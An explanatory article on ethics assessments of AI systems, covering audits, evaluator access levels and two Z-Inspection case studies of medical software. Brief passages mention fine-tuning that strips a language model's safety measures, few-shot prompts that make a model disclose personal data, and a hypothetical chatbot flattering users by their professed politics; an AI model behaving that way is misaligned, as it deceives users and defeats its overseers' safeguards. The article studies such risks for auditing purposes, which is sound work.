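# Assessing the Ethics of AI Systems During Development and After Completion

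## Ethics assessments, the stages of an AI system's life and the evaluator's access

An ethics assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured examination of whether the system, or its use, could wrong or harm people. The organisation that builds the system may do the assessment itself or bring in outsiders, and academics and journalists sometimes do one without being asked. An assessment can take place while the system is still a proposal, while engineers train and test it, or after it is in use.

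*Putting AI ethics to work* (Ayling and Chapman, 2021) places the ethics assessment of AI in a tradition that includes the technology assessments and environmental impact statements of the 1970s and the privacy impact assessments of the 1990s. Assessments specific to AI came after the publication of many sets of principles. In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) counted more than 70 documents of AI principles published over three years, with a good deal of agreement on values such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Developers found these principles too abstract to work with, and the effort shifted towards practical tools, such as forms to fill in and tests to run.

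### Harm and accuracy

A system can work as its engineers intended and still do harm. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) takes an example from environmental studies, a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting its surroundings. An engineer who checks only reliability will approve the plant. The paper also uses two invented clients of an AI consultancy as examples, one of which wants a tool that screens for child abuse. Such a tool might score each call to a child-protection hotline, and staff might investigate every call that scores above a threshold.

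A false positive is a case that the tool flags wrongly, so investigators visit a family that has done nothing, and at worst the family loses a child for a time. A false negative is a case that the tool should have flagged but did not. True positives and true negatives are the cases it gets right. The table uses made-up numbers for 1,000 calls, 50 of which concern a child in real danger.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | Tool that never flags |
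|---|---|---|---|
| Child in danger, call flagged (true positive) | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Child in danger, call not flagged (false negative) | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Child safe, call flagged (false positive) | 95 | 19 | 0 |
| Child safe, call not flagged (true negative) | 855 | 931 | 950 |
| Accuracy (share of all calls judged correctly) | 89.5% | 95.6% | 95.0% |

A tool that never flags anything is right 95% of the time but protects nobody. Raising the threshold for flagging increases accuracy from 89.5% to 95.6% and spares 76 innocent families an investigation, but it leaves 15 more endangered children without a visit. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Raji and colleagues call this a question about values, which nobody can answer without stating whose values they are applying.

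Assessors need to take the same care with errors in other fields. Morley and colleagues conclude that a credit algorithm that is right 99% of the time would wrongly refuse one applicant in a hundred. That follows only if every error is a refusal, but some may be loans to people who cannot repay them, which is a different harm. An ethics assessment therefore has to split errors by kind and then by who bears them, because a system with a low overall error rate can still produce most of its false alarms in one neighbourhood. It also covers matters that error rates don't measure, such as whether families can contest a score and whether anyone should be scoring them at all.

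### From purpose to retirement

For most purposes, an AI system's lifecycle can be divided into seven stages: purpose and design, data collection, training, testing, release, use and retirement. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses nine stages and separates testing, which checks that the software runs correctly, from validation, which checks whether its accuracy and fairness are good enough for deployment. Ayling and Chapman add procurement, since many organisations buy their AI from someone else. Neither scheme has a stage for retirement.

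At the hotline, the first stage consists mostly of meetings in which the agency decides whether it wants scores at all and what a score should predict. No database records which children were in danger, so the developers need a target label, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. They might choose whether a court later removed the child from home. Removals reflect the habits of caseworkers and judges as well as the danger to children, and a model that predicts removals well will reproduce those habits. At this stage, the developers can change the label in an afternoon.

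Data collection raises the matter of which years and districts to include. Families who use public clinics and benefits may have left far thicker files than families who pay privately. In training, the model picks up patterns that link the old files to the label. In testing, the developers try it on calls that it has not met before, and perhaps do a shadow run, in which the system scores live or recent cases without its output affecting anyone. (Hospitals call this a silent trial.)

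At release, the tool passes from the provider, which built it, to the deployer, which uses it on people, though one organisation can be both. Over the following years, staff read its scores and decide what to do about them. Kuehnert and colleagues point to research on child-abuse hotlines in which senior call workers were more likely to send a referral on for investigation, so the effect of a score may depend on who reads it. After the tool is retired, its old scores remain in the case files, and somebody has to decide whether anyone may still read them.

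Completion is the point at which a system is ready for use, even if its makers update it later. A contract might set that date for the hotline tool, but the date is hard to identify for many newer systems. The provider of a language model may retrain it or change the filters around it while keeping the product name. A deployer may fine-tune it, which means training it further on the deployer's own examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a language model's safety measures almost entirely. Even an unchanged model can become outdated as the people and cases it handles come to differ from those in its training data. An assessment therefore holds for one version in one setting, and one made after completion may still come before further updates.

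### The families of tools

An impact assessment is a structured forecast of a system's effects on people. An organisation usually makes one before the system is used and sometimes repeats it. It starts with a description of the proposed system and the people it will reach, and ends with either a ranking of possible harms and a plan for reducing them, or a decision to stop. The standard tool is the checklist. All 16 impact assessments that Ayling and Chapman examined had a checklist or questionnaire, but only five had a process for public participation, and one called for a baseline study, which records conditions beforehand. Public participation is routine in environmental assessment, and without a baseline it is hard to say later what the system changed. Checklists also have a known weakness, which is that people can tick the boxes without thinking through the risks. Raji and colleagues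 therefore advise against yes/no questions and recommend asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk.

Documentation tools produce evidence for someone else to judge. A datasheet, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components, records how a dataset was collected, whether there was an ethical review, and which uses the dataset suits. A model card records a trained model's intended use and its performance for different groups of people. Both depend on the candour of the developers who fill them in.

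Technical tests need a running system, or at least its outputs, and produce numbers. Turning a concern into a number takes several decisions, which *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) sets out for the risk that a language model discloses personal data entered into its context, in this case email addresses. Their firm, Eticas, sells audits. The test applies three levels of pressure. The model disclosed the address in 0% of trials when nothing prompted it to, in 51% after one worked example of a model disclosing such data, and in 84% after three examples. The method converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 (here 1, 4 and 5) and takes the worst, which gives the lowest grade, E. Averaging the three rates would give 45% and hide the finding that a single example makes the protection fail about half the time.

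The thresholds reflect moral judgements. A disclosure rate of 60% receives the highest severity grade when a user entered the data, but 30% is enough when the model memorised the data in training, because the person concerned then does not know about the exposure. The example's figures come from a published benchmark of an old model, GPT-4-0314, so they illustrate the grading but are not evidence about current systems. Eticas keeps its thresholds for most other risks private, which limits how far outsiders can check its grades.

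An audit checks a system, or its development process, against stated criteria and evidence. Ayling and Chapman reserved the word for checks on activity already under way, and found that the field uses "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely and sometimes interchangeably. Timing does not reliably distinguish the two, because the best-known internal audit scheme, a five-step process by Raji and colleagues, runs during development and ends before launch.

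In the first stage, scoping, the auditors read the product proposal, look for similar systems elsewhere, and write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. They hardly examine the system itself at this stage. In mapping, they establish who built which part, interview the engineers, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing foreseeable failures and ranking them. In artifact collection, they gather documents, including datasheets and model cards, and may have to write any that are missing. In testing, they try to provoke the failures on their list and chart each risk by its likelihood and severity. In reflection, they compare the results with the organisation's declared principles, then produce a plan for repairs, a file that preserves the history of the design, and a summary report.

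The paper uses its second invented client to show why the procedure should be run even where little seems to be at stake. This company wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles. Mapping identifies people whom such a booth would exclude, including autistic people and people from cultures with other customs about smiling in pictures. Possible remedies include retraining on more varied faces and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer wants it. The audit of the child-abuse tool may end with the project stalled or cancelled. Because both clients are fictional, the paper describes how such an audit would go but offers no evidence that one prevents harm. It acknowledges another weakness, which is that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they are auditing.

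External audits are done by a third party, who is more independent but tends to have less access to the system's internals. Raji and colleagues write that outside auditors can query a product but do not see its training data or intermediate models, and that they usually arrive after the product has already affected people. Even with limited access, one external audit of commercial face-analysis systems found a wide gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Some methods can be used at more than one stage. For example, teams have used Z-Inspection on a design and on a system in service.

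### What the evaluator can see

How much an evaluator can find in an audit depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, they can only give the system inputs and observe its outputs. This works well for testing how the system handles a particular case. At the hotline, an evaluator could submit pairs of invented calls that differ only in the caller's neighbourhood and compare the scores.

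Casper and colleagues describe the limits of testing a system only through its inputs and outputs. A test can prove that a failure exists, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so finding no failures proves little. The result also depends on which inputs the evaluator thought of. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The evaluator also cannot tell whether a good answer comes from the model itself or from a filter in front of it.

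White-box access lets an evaluator examine a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the values computed as it handles an input. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model. This makes it possible to investigate what the model could do but has not yet done, and where in the model a fault lies. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by tailoring its answers to whether they say they are conservative or liberal. Black-box testing can only collect conversations in which the chatbot did not do this. If an evaluator with white-box access finds that nobody can tell from the activations which politics the user professed, that is stronger evidence that the answers will not depend on it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for reading activations were still imperfect. Grey-box access falls between black-box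 and white-box access and shows some internal information, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word.

Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documents, internal test results and staff. It lets an evaluator investigate why the system turned out as it did and whether the developers behaved responsibly when they learned of a problem. An evaluator with all the weights of the hotline model could still fail to discover that its target label was court removals, but one conversation with a developer would reveal it.

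Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient in the title of their paper. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for every audit, because querying the real system yields concrete evidence of how that system behaves. The two positions are compatible, because documents may describe a model that differs from the one in service, and outputs alone do not explain why a system produced them. According to the second paper, white-box access includes source code but typically not the training data. Casper and colleagues do not count source code as white-box access, so an auditor who reports "white-box access" should list what that included.

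Providers have a reason to limit auditors' access to model weights, since leaked weights can expose trade secrets and enable misuse. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the provider's premises under confidentiality rules, much as nuclear inspectors and financial auditors do. When they wrote in January 2024, the publicly known voluntary external audits of leading proprietary models had relied mainly on black-box access.

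Early and late assessments are hard to compare because the early ones tend to be done by developers with full access to the system, and the late ones by outsiders with little. If an early assessment finds more, the greater access may be the reason. Assessments by an outside team with internal access before release, or by a deployer's own staff once the system is in use, help to separate the effect of stage from the effect of access.

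### The dilemma of control

Even an evaluator with perfect access cannot inspect effects that have not happened yet. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the consequences are hard to know early because the technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build social and economic life around it.

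Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. The remedies include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Decision-makers can also learn from similar technologies before they know much about the new one. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* goes further and denies that there is a true dilemma. For the hotline, Collingridge's advice might mean starting in one district and making sure that staff can still do the work without scores.

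The case for early ethical work rests on the second half of the dilemma. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, argue that values enter a system through the choice of problem, the data and the assumptions about users, and that a flaw from those stages may be too costly to repair if an auditor finds it at the end. Early assessors can also recommend that the system not be built, an option that later assessors have mostly lost. The argument is plausible, but Papademas and colleagues support it by citing other people's work on design. In their own study, they counted tools and did not compare outcomes.

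The reply is that how a system is used matters more than how it was designed. Raji and colleagues warn that designers work from an idealised picture of the system, and that the system in service can depart from it because the cases differ from the training data or because people put it to other purposes. They cite research that found large gaps between intended and actual use in criminal justice and web journalism. A careful design review of the hotline tool would miss a supervisor who begins to treat the score as an order two years later. Defenders of early work can answer that some misuse is foreseeable and that designers ought to plan for it. But designers can plan only for the misuse somebody thinks of, which strengthens the case for assessing the system again once it is in use. Legislators have also had to take a position on when to assess, in Canadian and European rules.

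### Where the existing tools cluster

There are many tools for assessing AI systems, but they are unevenly spread over the lifecycle. Three surveys have mapped this distribution, and each gave a different result.

Ayling and Chapman gathered 169 documents between May 2019 and December 2020 and kept the 39 that offered something practical. These were 16 impact assessments, 16 audits and 7 technical or design tools. Many were for use early on, when an organisation defines the use case and the design. Nearly all were for self-assessment, and the people on whom a system would be used had almost no part in applying them.

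Kuehnert and colleagues found that their 226 tools concentrated on the middle stages of an AI system's life. Only 82 (36.3%) showed any sign that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective, and even a hypothetical case study counted. Of these 82 tools, 59.8% addressed fitting the statistical model and 53.7% processing data, but only 17.1% addressed the first stage, in which an organisation asks whether it needs AI at all. Deployment was addressed by 23.2% and monitoring by 26.8%. Only two tools covered all nine stages: an accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office and a fairness checklist from Microsoft. Affected communities were an audience for 9.8% of the tools.

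The newest survey, by Papademas and colleagues, uses the catalogue of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which listed 938 tools on 17 July 2025. According to the survey's abstract, most tools and certifications are concentrated after development. However, the stage data behind that statement cover only the 24 entries that are trust marks, labels certifying that a system or organisation meets some standard. Trust marks need something finished to certify, so a lean towards validation and monitoring is to be expected and can't be generalised to the other 914 tools.

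Much of the disagreement arises because the teams counted different kinds of tools. A collection that is four-fifths impact assessments and audits will look different from one full of software for measuring bias, or from a set of certificates. The teams also assigned tools to stages differently. Ayling and Chapman recorded when someone would apply a tool, while Kuehnert and colleagues recorded which stage a tool addresses. Kuehnert and colleagues give the example of the model card, which a user may read after deployment but which they file under statistical modelling because it describes that work. The same card could therefore count as late in one survey and as mid-development in another without either team being wrong.

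One recurring finding is that most of the tools are for technical work and few are for the people the systems affect. Wong, Madaio and Merrill reached a similar view in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, through a close reading of 27 ethics toolkits. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, most of these toolkits centred on technical work with models, even where their authors had described fairness as both social and technical. None of these counts measures how often organisations use the tools, or whether anyone is better off when they do.

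## One assessment method used on a design and on a system in service

Z-Inspection is a method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, which teams can apply at any stage of the system's life. Outside experts work through it with the people responsible for the system, then make non-binding recommendations. In July 2021, the researchers behind the method published two assessments within a week of each other, one of a medical prototype in early design and one of software already in use on emergency calls in Copenhagen. Because both assessments used the same method, comparing them makes it easier to see how a system's stage affects its assessment, although the assessors also had much better access to the prototype.

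The method began as a university project. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) recall in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* that a group of computer scientists tried to assess a real system against the European Union's ethics guidelines and found that they could judge only its technical properties. They then recruited doctors, lawyers, ethicists and others. Members volunteer their time and take no money from the owners, the method's term for the people who develop or deploy the system. By 2023 the group had assessed four healthcare systems and one that monitors heather fields from satellite images.

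### The European guidelines and the ALTAI checklist

In April 2019, an expert group of the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. From these it derived seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: the system respects fundamental rights and leaves people a real part in decisions.
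- Technical robustness and safety: it is accurate, reliable and resistant to attack.
- Privacy and data governance: personal data stay private, and the data are sound.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand how an output came about.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it works for different groups of people, and those it affects have a say.
- Societal and environmental wellbeing: its wider effects on society, work and the environment are acceptable.
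- Accountability: someone answers for the outcomes, outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can obtain redress.

In 2020 the expert group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that developers fill in themselves and that is also available online. Vetter and colleagues found that parts of it did not fit their cases. Many of the robustness questions concern cyberattacks, but the devices they assessed had no internet connection. The advice to make a system suit the variety of preferences and abilities in society gives engineers little to act on. More seriously, nobody checks the answers, and a form completed once does not reflect later changes to the system. Vetter and colleagues still recommend ALTAI for finding areas that need a closer look.

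### The steps of a Z-Inspection

In the set-up phase, the team establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and which information is confidential, and checks for conflicts of interest. If an outside company built the system, it stays off the team, and sometimes the team must send it all questions through the system's owner. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 members, including technical and legal experts, ethicists, specialists in the field, and representatives of the system's users. The team then decides how much of the system's surroundings to include, such as the hospital where it runs and the laws that apply there.

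The assess phase begins with usage scenarios, which describe who uses the system and for what, whom it affects, and what each of these people expects of it. In a typical scenario from the Copenhagen case, a husband or wife finds the patient lifeless and calls the emergency number. An alert then appears on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher has to decide how to respond. Owners present the system at workshops, and the experts question them until both sides have the same understanding of what it does.

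Next, the experts write down the problems they see in their own words. They usually work in separate small groups, each from one field, so that no single view sways everyone. A doctor can object that a tool will cause needless operations without first deciding which ethical principle that violates. The groups then translate each issue into the fixed terms of the European guidelines. Vetter and colleagues found the four principles too coarse for this and the sub-headings under the seven requirements too numerous, so they used the seven requirements.

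The translation lets people from different fields compare their concerns, but it involves much judgement. In an assessment of software that scores lung damage in Covid-19 patients, more than 40 experts raised more than 50 issues, and different groups filed similar issues under very different requirements. The team used language-processing software to find the overlaps, then agreed on a final list.

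The team also looks for tensions, where serving one value harms another, and sorts them into three types. A true dilemma would arise in any system built for the same task, a dilemma in practice comes from the features of the particular system, and a false dilemma can be resolved with a known technical remedy. For a true dilemma, the team advises the owner to say openly which value it has favoured, while a dilemma in practice may call for more data or further testing.

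In the last task of the phase, the team checks claims against evidence, using a scheme borrowed from aviation and nuclear safety. A broad claim, such as "this software helps dispatchers", must be broken into narrower statements. The owner then supplies evidence for each statement and an argument that connects the evidence to it. Finally, in the resolve phase, the team makes its recommendations and, where necessary, plans further checks over time, which it calls ethical maintenance.

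### A skin-lesion prototype in early design

Melanoma causes more than 90% of deaths from skin tumours. In experiments, neural networks had classified images of suspicious moles at least as well as trained dermatologists, but doctors were reluctant to rely on results that came without reasons. A team at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), led by Andreas Dengel, built exAID, a prototype add-on that supplies reasons for an existing classifier's results. Given an image taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin, exAID estimates whether the mole shows features that dermatologists look for, such as irregular dots or a blue-whitish veil. It then produces a short text and a heatmap showing where the features are.

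*Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* (Zicari, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes three video workshops with 35 experts, who worked directly with the engineers. The experts first asked whether there was a real need for the system. DFKI had wanted to demonstrate that the results of a deep neural network can be explained, and had used public images and an openly available network to do so. The engineers had considered having dermatologists use the system or having patients screen themselves with it, but had not settled on either.

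The experts also reviewed the training images, which came from a small number of research centres and included no darker skin. The prototype was therefore suitable only for types I to III, the lighter half of the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. The data also lacked moles on the genitals, under the nails and in the mouth, as well as skin with tattoos, scars or burns. The experts asked what would prevent someone from using the tool on patients outside these limits, a question that had no answer at this stage.

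They disagreed about whether the missing skin types made the tool unfair. Melanoma is 20 to 30 times rarer among Black people than among white people, so a tool for lighter skin could be a reasonable response to unequal need. But Black patients who do get melanoma are more likely to die of it, partly because doctors diagnose them later. Overdiagnosis among people with better access to doctors may also explain some of the difference in incidence. Zicari and colleagues left the question open. Even if the argument from need is right, it only supports developing a tool for lighter skin first, not letting doctors use it on darker skin without a warning. The team insisted that patients be told about the limitation.

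The longest dispute was about overdiagnosis, which means correctly diagnosing a condition that would never have harmed the patient. This differs from a false positive because the mole really is a melanoma. Doctors cannot tell which early melanomas will spread, so they remove most of them. An Australian study cited in the workshops estimated that in 2012, 54% of melanoma diagnoses in women and 58% in men were overdiagnoses.

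Overdiagnosis can make a detection tool look much better than it is. Suppose doctors find dangerous melanomas in 10 patients, and 5 survive, a survival rate of 50%. A more sensitive tool then also finds harmless melanomas in 10 other people. The survival rate rises to 75% (15 of 20), but the same 5 people die. The specialists in evidence-based medicine therefore wanted to judge any such tool by how many deaths it prevented.

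The dermatologists on the team thought early detection was worth the harm it caused, because some of the melanomas found early would have spread and removing a mole is a small operation that needs no general anaesthetic. The specialists in evidence-based medicine replied that there was no good evidence that melanoma screening reduces deaths, and one of them had co-written a systematic review that looked for such evidence. The team's patient representative objected that only a patient can say whether a harm is small. There was some common ground, since dermatologists remove roughly 6 to 22 moles for every melanoma they find, and a tool that spared the benign ones would be welcome. But sparing benign moles would not reduce overdiagnosis, because the overdiagnosed lesions are melanomas.

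The team also proposed a test of whether the tool does harm. The tool passes if its rates of false positives and false negatives are both lower than those of current practice, and fails if both are higher. If one is lower and the other higher, the result depends on how serious each error is. The test identifies errors by comparing the tool's results with laboratory examination of the removed tissue. It cannot detect overdiagnosis, because laboratory examination confirms a melanoma whether or not it would ever have spread. A tool could therefore pass the test and still cause overdiagnosis, which had been the subject of half of the discussion.

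Before the workshops, exAID aimed to give dermatologists an understandable second opinion on the features of a mole. Zicari and colleagues report that the discussions led DFKI to redefine this aim, and that its engineers had not previously dealt with overdiagnosis. They do not give the new wording, so it is hard to tell how far the project changed direction. Zicari and colleagues also proposed treating the aim as a claim that the developers must support with evidence before anyone deploys the system.

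Much of that evidence could not exist yet. There had been no clinical trials, so nobody knew whether the explanations would improve a dermatologist's decisions, have no effect, or make wrong suggestions more persuasive. Dermatologists have no uniform criteria for reading these images, and many learn the technique at weekend courses or from books, so two dermatologists might interpret the same explanation differently. If patients used the tool at home, a smaller share of them would have melanoma than in a clinic, so a larger share of the tool's alarms would be false. How much larger would depend on who chose to use it.

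Three members of the expert team, including a journalist who had undergone skin checks for his own research, provided the patients' view. No patient group took part. The team expected patients to want plain language and a telephone support line, which is reasonable but remains a guess by experts. Zicari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and planned to bring in patient groups in the next phase.

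### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without resuscitation. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can tell the caller how to do chest compressions until the ambulance arrives. Copenhagen's dispatchers failed to recognise about a quarter of arrests. Each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handled only 10 to 20 arrests a year, so they had little practice.

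The city's emergency medical service commissioned a start-up to build software that transcribes each call as it happens and estimates from the words of the caller and the dispatcher whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. If the estimate passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen, and the dispatcher may follow or ignore it. An earlier version also analysed background noise, because patients in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp. But passing buses and scraping chairs made similar sounds and set off false alarms, so the developers dropped this feature. The service put the software into production in autumn 2020.

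*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes the assessment, which involved about 30 experts. To avoid a conflict of interest, the experts excluded the vendor and had no contact with it. They also signed no confidentiality agreement, so they had no access to the details of the model. Most of their information came from Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, the project's leader at the emergency service, who co-wrote the paper.

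The experts received anonymised data from a clinical trial, including the length of each call and when the dispatcher and the software recognised an arrest. They used these data to check the trial's calculations and reproduced its results. They had no audio and report no tests with calls of their own, so they had less than black-box access to the model. They could not find out, for example, how the software handled a particular accent.

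#### The retrospective study and the trial

Two studies measured the software's performance. The earlier one, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), tested it on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned cardiac arrests. The software took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 seconds for the dispatchers. According to a news summary, *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls* (2019), it also recognised more of the arrests than the dispatchers did, but a larger share of its alarms were false.

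The later study was a randomised trial that used the same model and ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report it in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The table compares the software with dispatchers in both studies.

| | Dispatchers, 2014 calls | Software, 2014 calls | Dispatchers, trial period | Software, trial period |
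|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised (sensitivity) | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly left alone (specificity) | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Alarms that were right (positive predictive value) | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

The software's positive predictive value is low mainly because cardiac arrests are rare. In the 2014 recordings, it detected about 770 of the 918 arrests. It also raised false alarms on 2.7% of the almost 108,000 other calls, or about 2,900 calls, so roughly four in five of its alarms were false.

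These figures describe the software on its own. To test whether it helped dispatchers, the researchers randomly chose whether to show them the alert on each of 5,242 calls where the software had raised an alarm. They then analysed the 654 calls that a national register confirmed as cardiac arrests and that met their other criteria. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and dispatchers in both were about equally likely to start giving resuscitation instructions.

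The alerts may still have helped. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of ten points, but dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests in the sample, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 points. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts and done better on calls where the alert was hidden, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

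The trial also did not measure survival. Blomberg told the assessors that doing so would have required several emergency services or about eight years. The researchers estimated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests but dispatched emergency ambulances 1,519 more times. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest recognised, and whether that is worthwhile depends on who else needs those ambulances.

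#### The issues the assessors raised

The assessors condensed their concerns into ten issues and assigned each one to a requirement.

| Requirement | Issues in the Copenhagen case |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Whether the software advises dispatchers or controls them; who should have consented to the trial |
| Technical robustness and safety | False alarms; possible cyberattacks; unclear status as a medical device |
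| Privacy and data governance | Who can identify callers from the stored data |
| Transparency | No explanation for an alert |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data that may not cover all languages and accents; lack of diversity in the trials |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Whether the software is useful enough to deploy |
| Accountability | None of the ten |

Zicari and colleagues do discuss accountability elsewhere, pointing out that an injured patient would struggle to prove the software defective while its workings remain secret. The topic is missing from the final list, which shows how much the sorting can affect the result.

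One of the assessors' main worries was alert fatigue, because fewer than one alert in five was right and people who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore all of them. The assessors also suggested that dispatchers distrusted the software, that the service had introduced it badly, or that the alert was too easy to overlook. They first present these as hypotheses, but their recommendations state that a lack of trust had affected the trial's outcome, although the trial did not measure trust. Blomberg and colleagues conclude more cautiously that dispatchers did not seem to comply with the alerts and should have had more training. Neither paper reports that anyone asked dispatchers why they passed over correct alerts.

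Language was another concern. The assessors heard at a workshop that the software missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish, had a strong dialect, or were not beside the patient. The developers had trained it on Danish calls, although the paper says at one point that Swedish and English speakers were well represented. Some dispatchers, by contrast, can switch to English or German. The language problem is plausible, but the paper gives no error rates by language, so the assessment doesn't show how large it was.

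Dispatchers also could not tell what had triggered an alert. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* uses the software as an example of a medical AI that gives no explanations. Zicari and colleagues recommended showing dispatchers which words had contributed most to an alert, so that they could spot errors. This might help, but dispatchers would have to read the explanation during a time-critical call, and no one had tested whether it would improve their decisions.

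The assessors also asked whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. The software catches more cardiac arrests than they do, so making its alerts compulsory would probably save some lives. But it would also send many more ambulances to people who do not need them and take the decision away from trained staff. The assessors classed this conflict between autonomy and accuracy as a true dilemma. Their other recommendations included involving patients and callers, retraining the model on more representative calls, and asking the Danish authorities whether the software needed certification as a medical device.

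### Findings that depended on the stage

The question of whether the system was needed came up in both cases. At DFKI, it led the engineers to reconsider what they were building. By the time the assessors in Copenhagen asked how much benefit would justify using the software, the service had already commissioned it, trained its staff and put it into production. The service could still have switched the software off, but the assessors don't report that it reconsidered using it. One case at each stage can't show that early questions always have more influence, but the difference fits Collingridge's argument that a technology becomes harder to control once people have organised their work around it.

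The retrospective study suggested that the software would help, since it was faster than dispatchers and caught more cardiac arrests. But when dispatchers saw its alerts on live calls, their recognition of arrests hardly changed, which no review of the design could have shown. Live operation also revealed that the servers were too small, and about a quarter of the calls in the trial period went unprocessed.

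But a system can be in live use without being in full production. Blomberg's team finished collecting the trial's calls in December 2019, the service put the software into production in autumn 2020, and the results appeared in January 2021. In the paper, the researchers advise further consideration before anyone implements such a tool in clinical practice, although their own service was already using it. Neither paper explains why the service went ahead. All the performance figures in the assessment of the system in service come from the 2014 recordings or the trial, and none come from its time in production.

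Several of the Copenhagen findings could also have been made much earlier. Anyone who looked at the training data could have asked about callers who do not speak Danish. The retrospective study had already shown that about four in five alarms were false, which made alert fatigue foreseeable before the trial began. The lack of explanations followed from the choice of model. The service could have settled whether the system was a medical device before using it on live calls.

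The closest parallel between the cases is the gap in the training data. The DFKI prototype had no images of darker skin, and the Copenhagen software was trained on Danish speech. DFKI's assessors found the gap while the engineers could still choose other images or restrict the tool's use before any patient relied on it. In Copenhagen, the gap came up when a call service was already using the software, and closing it would mean collecting new recordings and retraining the model. Zicari and colleagues similarly called for requiring that independent experts be able to assess such systems before deployment.

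Access to the developers may explain part of the difference. DFKI's engineers took part in the workshops and could answer questions about their data and code, while the Copenhagen assessors had ruled out contact with the vendor. In a later assessment with the vendor's engineers present, assessors might have learned which words triggered an alert or how error rates varied by language.

Both cases also rest on the untested assumption that people make better use of an AI system when it explains its output. DFKI built exAID because it believed explanations would help doctors use a classifier. In Copenhagen, the assessors thought the lack of explanations might be why dispatchers passed over correct alerts. Neither team had run the trial needed to test this, which would compare alerts with and without explanations.

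### Limits of the method and the authors' replies

All the assessments Vetter and colleagues describe were voluntary self-assessments. The owner asks for the assessment, provides most of the information and decides what to do with the advice. Vetter and colleagues admit that owners may withhold information or ignore unwelcome results. They also noticed that owners tended to control the account of how a system would be used and whom it would affect, even when they had little experience of its wider effects.

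They respond by demanding precise claims that the team can verify. That would be a good safeguard, but the Copenhagen paper left the verification of claims to a later publication. The anonymised trial data allowed the assessors to make one important check, but they mostly had to rely on the owner's word for other claims, such as the report of trouble with dialects.

Owners also help write up the results. Dengel and two of his DFKI colleagues co-authored the skin-lesion paper, and Blomberg and a colleague co-authored the Copenhagen one. Both papers still list serious problems. But an owner who dislikes scrutiny can decline to take part, so the published cases probably come from unusually cooperative organisations. The authors see an advantage in this because, in their experience, owners who volunteer are more open to recommendations and more willing to discuss matters that no law requires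 them to address.

The method's own contribution is harder to judge. Nobody had a second team assess the same system with ALTAI alone, or compared similar projects with and without an assessment. A few dermatologists and a statistician might have raised overdiagnosis in an informal discussion. Vetter and colleagues kept a change to the method only if it had proved useful in at least one further assessment, but they judged the usefulness themselves. They also compare the design of Z-Inspection with that of other frameworks, but don't test which finds more problems or prevents more harm.

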